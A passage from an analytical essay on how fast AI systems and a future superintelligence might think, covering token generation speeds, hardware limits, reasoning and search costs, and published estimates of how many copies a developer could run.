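| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, the extra exchanges take more time than the faster reading saves. Engineers would wire a large group of chips differently, so the last row understates the speed, but better wiring does not remove the limit. Someone with 2,600 chips can run a hundred copies at 234 tokens a second each, but cannot run one copy at 23,400.

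A 2022 calculation by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who has forecast AI systems much faster than people, found that without these delays, eight times as many chips would make one copy four times faster at twice the cost per token. In Erdil's fuller analysis, starting each calculation takes about 4 microseconds and starting each exchange between chips takes another 6.8. A standard 80-layer model goes through 320 such rounds per token, which adds up to 3.5 milliseconds. Even with infinitely fast memory, it would therefore stay below 290 tokens a second on this hardware if it produced one token at a time.

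Newer chips have increased the speed of a single AI system by less than their rated arithmetic speed has risen. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, stored at one byte per weight, could generate at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. Doubling memory speed alone cuts the time per token by at most about 20%. The number of layers matters more, because layers run one after another.

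Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Providers reached 400 tokens a second with Llama 3 8B. From that figure, the rule predicts 135 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion, both consistent with the speeds providers offered. Google's PaLM models, which ran on different chips, also fit the rule well.

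Extending the rule to much larger models gives some support to the slow view. A model with 100 trillion weights, about as many as the human brain has synapses, would write 3.6 tokens a second on 2024 hardware, which is close to the pace of ordinary speech. But that model would be about 185 times larger than the largest one Erdil checked the rule against, a PaLM model with 540 billion weights. The rule also applies only to dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. One of these, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion weights, yet Erdil put its top speed at 215 tokens a second, compared with 122 for a dense model with 405 billion weights.

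### Getting several tokens from one pass

Those top speeds assume speculative decoding, which partly avoids the one-token-at-a-time rule. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a question. The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under each model. At the first rejection, it supplies its own token and discards the rest of the draft. The acceptance rule ensures that any given text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

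In speculative decoding, if the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. Erdil found acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for Llama models. He calculated that speculative decoding would raise the speed of the 405-billion-weight Llama from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by 12%.

A superintelligence could also use speculative decoding, but perhaps with less benefit. The technique works when a much weaker model can predict what the stronger one will write next. This is easy at the end of a common phrase, but harder when the stronger model produces an idea that the weaker one never would have.

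### What extra speed costs

Erdil's estimates for the 405-billion-weight Llama imply that doubling its speed can raise the price per token nearly 170-fold. In an efficient set-up, eight H100s serve 58 users, each of whom gets 61 tokens a second for $1.31 per million tokens. In the fastest, 48 H100s serve one user, who gets 122 tokens a second. At the $2 an hour he assumes for each chip, that user would pay about $220 per million tokens. A provider could probably offer most of that speed for much less by serving a few users at a time, but it couldn't make a copy ten times faster with the same type of chip, however much it spent.

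Customers seem willing to pay for speed. To match the prices providers charged, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much.

AI companies have begun selling this trade-off. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast as usual at six times the price, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. By June, Anthropic charged a third as much for fast mode on Opus 4.8, or about twice that model's standard price. In later documentation, Anthropic still lists a speed-up of up to 2.5 times and says that fast mode uses the same model with settings that favour speed over cost. It does not describe the settings, though smaller batches would have this effect. OpenAI also offers up to 2.5 times the usual speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, and guarantees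 large customers more than 80 tokens a second almost all the time, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*.

### Speeds measured in 2025 and 2026

The most capable models still generate text at close to the speed Erdil calculated in 2024. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* covers OpenAI's flagship of September 2026 at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis measured the model at 54 tokens a second in an early reading and 71 in a later one. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5.

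These figures are approximate because speeds change as providers add chips or gain users, and because testers define speed differently. On one page, Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens by the total time a request takes, while in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* it measures speed only after the first text arrives.

Smaller models are faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking from June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens a second. Inception's Mercury 2 is first, at 1,075. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and improves them together over several rounds, so it needs fewer sequential steps per token. Inception claimed 1,009 tokens a second at launch, but an independent measurement in March was about 655, according to the news page AI := Driven (2026).

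Some chip makers have designed their hardware for speed. Groq keeps weights in on-chip memory that runs at up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as fast as an H100's. But Erdil found that Groq was usually only two or three times faster than the best service on Nvidia chips, which fits his conclusion that memory is not the main limit when many chips work together. Groq's own figure for one small OpenAI model is 1,000 tokens a second, according to jezzarax's *Quick LLM API pricing comparison*. Cerebras, which makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, has announced 969 tokens a second for the 405-billion-weight Llama, according to an item listed in Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory*. That is eight times the highest speed Erdil thought possible on H100s.

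### What these speeds mean in human terms

Expressing these speeds as multiples of human speed requires a figure for human speed, and nobody knows the right one. The table uses speech at 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens a second.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speaking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 54 to 71 | 16 to 21 |
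| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 67 |
| Mercury 2 | 655 to 1,075 | 200 to 320 |
| Llama 405B on Cerebras | 969 | 290 |

The multiples in the table depend on the human rate used for comparison. Someone typing quickly writes about one word a second, and using that rate would more than double every multiple. Ordinary silent reading runs at about four words a second, which would cut them by more than a third. Fifty tokens a second is about nine times that reading speed, though Erdil called it "not too far from human reading speed".

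None of these rates measures thought. Erdil instead compared the amount of computation done by brains and models. He put the brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate, and a leading model of 2024 at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. At those rates, the brain's computation would be enough to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. If a model needs that many tokens to match one second of human thought, and GPT-6 Astra's tokens take about as much computation as those of the 2024 models, then Astra, at 71 tokens a second, thinks 14 to 140 times more slowly than a person. On this basis Erdil saw "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people.

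The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of at least 300, and both methods are flawed. Much of the brain's arithmetic goes on seeing, moving and running the body, which a model writing an essay does not have to do. Models also draft usable code and prose far faster than people can, which would be strange if they thought a hundred times more slowly. But a lot of human thinking is not done in words. An engineer can picture how a part will jam in a mechanism in a second or so, while a model might need hundreds of tokens to work out the same thing. At the speeds of late 2026, a frontier model is slower than a person only on work where it needs more than about 50 to 70 tokens to match one second of human thought. Whether hard problems meet that condition depends on how much reasoning a model needs to solve them.

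### The case for much higher speeds

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, argues that the speeds of 2025 were nowhere near the limit. His starting point was a demonstration in which Cerebras ran a 70-billion-weight Llama at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds. He listed ten ways to go faster, which mostly do one of the following:

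- **Write fewer tokens.** Developers could design a terser programming language, give the model a larger vocabulary, or train it to reach its answer without writing out every step.
- **Do less work for each token.** They could store weights less precisely, remove unimportant ones, merge several layers into one wide layer, or let the model stop early on easy tokens.
- **Build faster hardware.** They could run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, build a model's weights permanently into a chip, or compute with light.

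He also suggested running several short attempts in parallel and keeping the best. With everything combined, he would not be surprised if the task took 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup.

Gwern is guessing, and some of his guess looks optimistic. He imagines halving a model a dozen times. If he means its size, 70 billion weights would shrink to about 17 million, and so small a model probably couldn't still write the program. The savings also overlap, because a model that has already lost most of its layers has few left to merge. But he seems right that nothing in nature requires a human-level AI to run at human speed. He also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs written in milliseconds. He is interested in contests where the faster side wins even if it is less clever, such as high-frequency trading.

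Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more abstract argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain it in the online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. They grant that one neural spike may take a thousand transistor operations to reproduce, one after another. A transistor can switch a billion times a second and a fast neuron fires a hundred times, so a digital brain could still think 10,000 times faster than a person:

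10^9 switches per second ÷ (1,000 switches per spike × 100 spikes per second) = 10,000

The argument concerns only the operations that have to happen in sequence. Critics objected that a spike involves far more than a thousand operations, which may be true but doesn't refute the argument. If a spike needs a million operations and most of them can happen at once, a designer can use more transistors and lose no time.

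The argument assumes that every neuron has its own circuits, all working at the same time, and it allows no time for moving data between them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the simplest version of such a device could not learn, because its wiring would be fixed. They offer the comparison as a bound on one aspect of what physics allows, which is reasonable. But If Anyone Builds It also claims that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster than biological ones "using only computing hardware that already exists in 2025", which is true of the transistors but not of any computer built from them. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with modern transistors, would probably run a spiking emulation about 40 times slower than real time. At 10,000 times human speed, the same emulation would have ten nanoseconds for each round of updates, about a hundredth of the time one hop across LineShine's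 network takes.

A designer of software for AI chips, commenting on Erdil's 2024 post, estimated that giving each of a model's 175 billion weights its own multiplying unit would take as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. If each layer took ten clock ticks, 100 layers would take about 0.6 microseconds, and the model could write over a million tokens a second. By the same estimate, one unit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take as much silicon as about 180 million H100s.

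Another participant in the thread replied that a chip with 10^15 such units would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The original commenter answered that nobody would build it as one chip, and that linking many small chips with optical fibre would avoid most of the problem. But the commenter conceded that nobody would build such a system at all for now, because the same silicon earns far more when many users share it, and that experiments and robots could not keep up with such a mind.

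The physical limits are probably far above human speed, but we can infer little from them about the speed of the first superintelligence. Its developers will run it on the chips they have, which will mostly be general-purpose because the developers will still be changing the model's design. Several of Gwern's methods also require a finished model. Developers cannot build a model's weights into a chip until the weights are final. They usually make a small, fast copy of a large model by training the copy on the large model's answers, so the large model has to exist first. Chips like those from Cerebras are an exception, since they already run other companies' models and could speed up a new system early if it fits on them.

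Another commenter in the same thread argued that whenever computers have managed a task, they have done it far faster than people. A reply pointed out that the margin varies widely. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but at 50 tokens a second a language model writes only about twenty times faster than a quick typist. There is also a precedent for a capable machine that was slower than people. According to the same thread, a chess program on an ordinary home computer in 1997 could play as well as the best humans only if it had orders of magnitude more time than they had. Deep Blue beat Kasparov under normal time limits that year because IBM ran it on a supercomputer.

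## How long reasoning and search take on hard tasks

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task if it uses a lot of test-time compute. Developers use that compute in three main ways. The most direct is to have the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, and ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as long. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and keep one, such as the answer that comes up most often. With enough chips, a thousand attempts take little longer than one, but they use a thousand times as much compute and occupy hardware that could run other copies of the model. The third way is search with checking, in which a program tests a batch of attempts, perhaps by running the code they contain, and the model uses the results to write a better batch in the next round. Each attempt uses more compute, and each round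 makes the task take longer because the model has to write new attempts and wait for the tests.

Suppose a person solves a problem in an hour, and that the hour's thinking amounts to 10,000 tokens. A model that writes ten times as fast could produce 10,000 tokens in six minutes. But if it follows many dead ends and needs a million tokens, it finishes nine hours after the person:

model's time ÷ person's time = 100 times the tokens ÷ 10 times the speed = 10

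The same million tokens would take less time if the developer divided them up:

| How the model spends a million tokens | Time to an answer |
|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 10 hours |
| Ten rounds of ten attempts, with a five-minute test after each round | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| A hundred attempts at once | 6 minutes |

All three cost about the same, but they don't solve the same problems. Parallel attempts work only if a short attempt has some chance of success and somebody can tell which one is right. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance, at least one of a hundred succeeds more than 99% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports tests of a GPT-5 agent (the model plus software that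 lets it use tools) on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with that last group.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI gave the ARC Prize foundation early access to o3, a model trained to reason at length. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of them easy, but GPT-4o, a leading model earlier that year, had scored 5%. The results below are for 100 puzzles that the foundation keeps off the internet, and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), including its later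 corrections.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Minutes per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 | $4,560 |

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, said his ten-year-old could solve ARC Prize's puzzles in about four minutes. By that informal standard, o3 took a third as long as a child on its low setting and more than three times as long on its high setting, which produced its best score.

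Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the high setting used 57 million tokens, or some 43 million words, per puzzle. It made 170 times as many attempts in about ten times as long, which suggests that running them in parallel saved a lot of time. But the times are hard to interpret, because o3 would have needed to write over 700 tokens a second to finish a 56,000-token attempt in the low setting's 1.3 minutes. That is about ten times the rate implied by the high setting's figures. OpenAI may have used faster hardware for the low setting, or the testers may have averaged the time over puzzles that ran simultaneously.

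The cost estimates for o3 have changed twice. The first estimate for the low setting was $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each (Willison, 2024). OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, and in March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. That raised the low setting to around $200 per puzzle, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, and the high setting from about $3,000 to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The figures in the table date from December 2025, when ARC Prize applied o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The number of tokens stayed the same throughout, so it is a better guide than the price to how much work o3 did.

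ARC Prize expected models to become cost-competitive with people on these puzzles fairly soon, and they have. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people, and o3 cost nearly 9,000 times as much on its high setting. In July 2026 ARC Prize reported 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. Part of the improvement may come from training on such puzzles, which OpenAI also did with o3.

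The price of an answer can fall without the answer arriving sooner. If tokens cost $10 per million, $0.52 buys 52,000 of them, nearly as many as a single o3 attempt used. A model writing them in one chain at 60 tokens a second would need about 14 minutes, as long as o3's high setting took. Most of the saving could have come from cheaper tokens and from no longer needing a thousand attempts, neither of which shortens the wait by much.

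### What longer tasks cost

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and the models of late 2025, the number of tokens agents generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, according to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. The tasks also grew very roughly 3,600-fold in length, from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take a few hours. On those figures, the number of tokens needed to do one second of human work rose about thirtyfold.

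Ord mainly wanted to know how much an agent costs per hour of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person two hours, he divides the cost of attempting such a task by two. He first asked METR how much it spent on each model, but METR keeps its tests running well past the point where more tokens help, so the totals would have been misleading. He instead used a chart METR had published for GPT-5, which plots the length of task each model can manage against the money spent on tokens.

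On that chart, a human software engineer costs at best $120 an hour, and the rate hardly changes with the length of the task. As spending on a model rises, its hourly cost falls to a minimum, which Ord calls its sweet spot, and then climbs until extra money achieves almost nothing. At its sweet spot, o3 cost $40 an hour and xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40. Near their limits, o3 cost $350 an hour and Grok 4 cost $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, as much as the engineer, on two-hour tasks, which it got wrong half the time.

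For GPT-5, this means about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task takes a person 2.7 times as long, but running GPT-5 on it costs about 25 times as much. Since the cost is for tokens, the model's working time should also rise steeply. If GPT-5 finished the shorter task in ten minutes and its time grew as fast as its cost, it would need about four hours for the longer one, twice as long as the person. The increase in time is probably smaller, because part of the cost is for rereading earlier text, which takes less time than writing.

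Ord concluded that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents will lag increasingly far behind METR's headline results. He listed several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true costs could be several times lower. He also had not plotted hourly cost against release date, so his data show only that models that can do longer tasks tend to cost more per hour, not that hourly cost rises over time.

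The comparison with wages is also open to question. It treats a two-hour task as worth exactly twice a one-hour task, but an agent that can finish a long job alone also saves someone from having to divide it up and join the pieces. The cost of a given ability also falls after a model first reaches it, as it did on ARC-AGI-1. Ord allows for this, and expects users to wait until the newest abilities become affordable.

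With later models, a task that costs more does not necessarily take longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on a set of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting uses a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol but costs $7.09 per task, about 15% more. If both models generated tokens at the same speed, Astra would spend a third as long writing.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's researchers time skilled people on each task, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon, METR's headline measure. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of those researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. The horizon doesn't measure the model's own working time,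 which could be much shorter.

METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, and says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". Agents take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go, and many also write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the company that serves the model and the software around it.

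"Several times faster" applies only to the tasks an agent completes, which are mostly the easier ones. An agent may use its whole token allowance before failing. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would have been quicker. But METR leaves out people who gave up or failed, and counting them could make the tasks look longer (METR, 2026).

Unreliability also adds to wall-clock time. METR estimates that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before it is worth handing over. If an agent takes 20 minutes on a task that would take a person two hours, but the person needs an hour to check the result and half the results are wrong, the person would often have finished sooner alone.

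### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The best-documented long job of 2026 is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move the program from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig.

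Jarred Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. In the full run, one copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The translation took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time went to making the new program pass Bun's existing tests.

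The job took 11 days and used about $165,000 of tokens. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the AI-assisted rewrite 33 times faster. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, three engineers working 2,000 hours each would have cost $720,000. Claude's tokens cost about $27 for each of those 6,000 hours.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody tested his estimate. But he knows the program well, having written its first version alone in a year. Even if the engineers would have needed only three months, the rewrite was about eight times faster. Other people have confirmed parts of his account. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an independent study of the project's history, counts just over a million lines of Rust and 6,755 saved changes in ten days. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code,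 Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version is in everyday use. He also noted that Sumner took much longer to publish his account than to finish the rewrite.

Bun lists 19 known cases where the rewrite broke something that had worked before, all since fixed. About 4% of the new code is in blocks where Rust's main safety checks do not fully apply. Three engineers working for a year might have produced cleaner code.

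Claude wrote 690 million tokens over the 11 days. At 60 tokens a second, a single copy would have needed about 133 days to write them, and 64 copies about two. The other nine days must have gone on reading, waiting for compilers and tests, and periods when fewer copies were running. A slow search command once froze the machine's disk for minutes, and early on, copies undid changes that others had not yet saved. A faster model would have shortened the 11 days only slightly.

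The Bun rewrite does little to settle Ord's question, because METR would probably not count it as one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the rewrite was similar, because different copies of Claude could translate its 1,448 files separately and use a large set of tests to catch mistakes. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days* mentions comparable projects, including a two-week move of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. These were also rewrites of existing software, so there was an original to copy from.

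### Which work is slow

Current systems are usually faster than experts on tasks they can complete in a few tries, and on large jobs that divide into such tasks and have automatic tests. Slow settings give the best results on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, particularly when each step depends on the last. For GPT-5, that limit was tasks that take people around two hours. Hard research may combine all the conditions that slow these systems down, since the reasoning is long, attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, and checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory.

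The limit moves as models improve, as it did in chess and olympiad mathematics. A task that needs a huge search now may need only a short chain of reasoning a year later. Better use of memory can have the same effect. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher and moved through the games much faster once it could keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra generally needs about as many moves as people do once it has worked out a game's rules, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

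The first superintelligence would probably follow the same pattern. It could be faster than people at nearly everything they can do and still spend weeks on the problems that show it is superhuman. If no person has solved those problems, nobody can say whether it is slower than a person at them.

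## Why scarce compute may mean few copies rather than slow ones

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can run the finished model on them. Anyone with enough hardware to train the first superintelligence could therefore probably run at least one copy at full speed, and a shortage of compute would mainly limit the number of copies. This is the strongest objection to the idea that such a shortage would make the first superintelligence slow.

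An example with made-up numbers shows how large the margin could be. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, so its chips average about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The model has 10^12 active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If ten tokens match one second of human thought, the running requirement *c* is 2 × 10^13 FLOP, and the chips can support

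5.8 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^13) = 2.9 million human-speed copies

The real number would be lower, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one. At a tenth of the training rate, there would be about 290,000 copies, though that may be too pessimistic. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that chips serving users reach 10% of their theoretical speed, compared with 30% or 40% in its estimates of a company's total compute. A drop of that size would leave at least 700,000 copies.

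### Why training leaves so much capacity

A bigger model doesn't remove the margin, because it needs more computing per token both during training and afterwards. The margin depends on how much material the model learns from and how quickly. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computing as writing one, so the model in the example learned from about 83 trillion tokens. The developer's chips processed them in 100 days, while a single reader at ten tokens a second would need more than 260,000 years.

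Even a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need a lot of hardware for its training. To give it 30 years of experience in 100 days, the developer would have to run it at about 110 times human speed, or run about 110 copies at human speed that share what they learn. If the hardware could run only one copy, at the hundredth of human speed that jpaulson predicted, the same experience would take 3,000 years.

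This reasoning does not apply to a brain emulation, which gets its knowledge from the scanned brain and needs no training. It is also weaker for a model that relies on test-time compute, because the developer can raise *c* after training by letting the model reason longer.

### How much a second of thought would have to cost

In the example, a single copy running on all the chips would think more slowly than a person only if *c* rose by a factor of 2.9 million, or 290,000 at the lower efficiency. The table shows what the same chips could do at larger values of *c*.

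| What one second of thought takes | *c* in FLOP | At the training rate | At a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens from the example model | 2 × 10^13 | 2.9 million copies | 290,000 copies |
| Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain | 10^15 | 58,000 copies | 5,800 copies |
| A hundred times as many tokens as in the first row | 2 × 10^15 | 29,000 copies | 2,900 copies |
| Spiking emulation | 10^18 | 58 copies | 6 copies |
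| Carlsmith's high estimate for the brain | 10^21 | one copy at *s* = 0.06 | one copy at *s* = 0.006 |
| Electrophysiology emulation | 10^22 | one copy at *s* = 0.006 | one copy at *s* = 0.0006 |

Only the last two rows fit the slow view, and Carlsmith thought a requirement above 10^21 FLOP unlikely.

In the second row, a developer could have plenty of compute and still have a slow system. A second of human thought would take 500 tokens, in line with the hundreds in Erdil's comparison of brains and models, so a copy writing 60 tokens a second would think at roughly an eighth of human speed. At the lower efficiency, the developer could run about 48,000 of these copies at once, and buying more chips would only add more copies.

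### Published estimates of copies and speed

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt made one of the more detailed forecasts of the language models of 2030. He started from the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could have produced 900 billion tokens. At his figure of 500 tokens a minute for human thought, that is about 3,400 years of thinking. He assumed that training compute would grow 33,000-fold by 2030, while the compute needed to run a model would grow only by the square root of that factor. After adjusting for GPT-3's inefficient design and a likely shortage of training data, he estimated that a 2030 training run would use enough compute for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If the run lasted no more than 1.2 years, its chips could run at least 1.5 million copies of the model at human speed.

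Steinhardt's median forecast was that each copy of a 2030 model would run at five times human speed, and the middle half of his probability ran from 0.5 to 20 times. He therefore gave about a one-in-four chance that these models would think at less than half human speed, even though he expected enough hardware for over a million copies. Five times his estimate of human speed is about 42 tokens a second, and GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, already writes 54 to 71, so by his measure it exceeds his median. That measure assumes that a token represents as much thinking for a model as for a person.

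Hadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* takes the forecast to mean 1.8 million copies working at five times human speed, which would finish 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Matching that would take about 40 million people working 2,000 hours a year, and the world has around 30 million software engineers. But the chips that trained the model could run that many copies at that speed only if training took no more than 2.4 months. If training took 1.2 years, they could run about 300,000 copies at that speed. One commenter objected that, past a certain point, learning may depend on serial thinking time, so more copies would not help. The only example of such work anyone in the thread gave was a vague reference to some maths problems.

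The best-known figures come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from his 2024 essay. The resources used to train such a model can run "millions of instances" of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Together they would do the work of at least ten million human-speed minds, and possibly hundreds of millions. Amodei does not show how he got these numbers. Later in the 2026 essay he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, and then that they can take ten cognitive actions for every human one, so he probably did not mean the speeds to be precise.

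*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research, has fewer copies but similar speeds. In March 2027, its leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. A later chart shows 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed.

In the *Compute Forecast* behind the scenario, Dean assumed that the company would use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, and worked out their speed from how fast chips can read memory. His table lists 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. His summary gives higher figures of about a million copies at 50 times human speed. He put human thought at ten words a second, so 430 tokens a second is only about 32 times human speed.

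Dean also calculated the tradeoff between copies and speed for a model with 10 trillion parameters on a thousand future chips. If each chip holds the whole model and serves 440 copies, there are 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share each model and serve ten copies, there are 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are over 99% fewer copies. Even the slower arrangement is over three times human speed by Dean's measure. Both arrangements depend on a chip that he expected AI companies to design in 2027, partly with AI's help, and the faster one assumes that sending data between chips causes no delay.

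Other estimates are also large. A speaker quoted in *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, thought that GPT-4's developer could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second, and that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of GPT-5. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates about 7 million, but only for tasks that AI could already do. It divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. That estimate covers all the chips, not one developer's share.

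Prices give a rough check on the worked example. About 145,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could do the training run, so the lower figure of 290,000 copies is two human-speed minds per chip. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed used the price of tokens and the cost of running chips to estimate that half an hour on one H100 was worth an hour of expert labour, again on tasks that models could already do. That is also two people per chip, though the close agreement is partly luck.

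### If the ability comes from test-time compute

All these estimates are for models whose ability comes mainly from training, or for tasks that models can already do with little compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord considered what would happen if the first human-level system instead relied heavily on inference compute. He pointed out that the number of copies falls in proportion to the compute each one uses. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference compute to reach a given level, its developer can use it on only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready.

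Ord argued that this would also raise the price of the first human-level systems. Each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, so the first ones might cost more than the people they could replace. A system that expensive could not pay for its own growth by renting chips to run more copies, which would earn money to rent still more. Researchers could then study it, and governments could see it demonstrated, before it had much effect on the world.

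*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord's revised version for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is more explicit about speed. In a footnote, he wrote that it may be better to think of the systems as a hundred times slower rather than a hundred times fewer. Starting from Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed, he concluded that systems that become intelligent through extra inference "may be slower than humans". He added that the total work per day is the same either way.

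The same amount of extra compute can go to parallel attempts at a problem or to a longer chain of reasoning, but people dealing with the system would notice the difference. Parallel attempts reduce the number of problems the developer can work on at once. Only a longer chain of reasoning makes the system think slowly, and it would do so even if the developer had spare chips.

At the lower efficiency, the model in the example would also need 290,000 times as much test-time compute before one human-speed copy used all the chips. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in test-time compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so this increase would help about as much as a training run nearly 7,000 times larger. He noted that many techniques stop helping long before this point, although OpenAI had shown its o3 model making good use of 10,000 times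 as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

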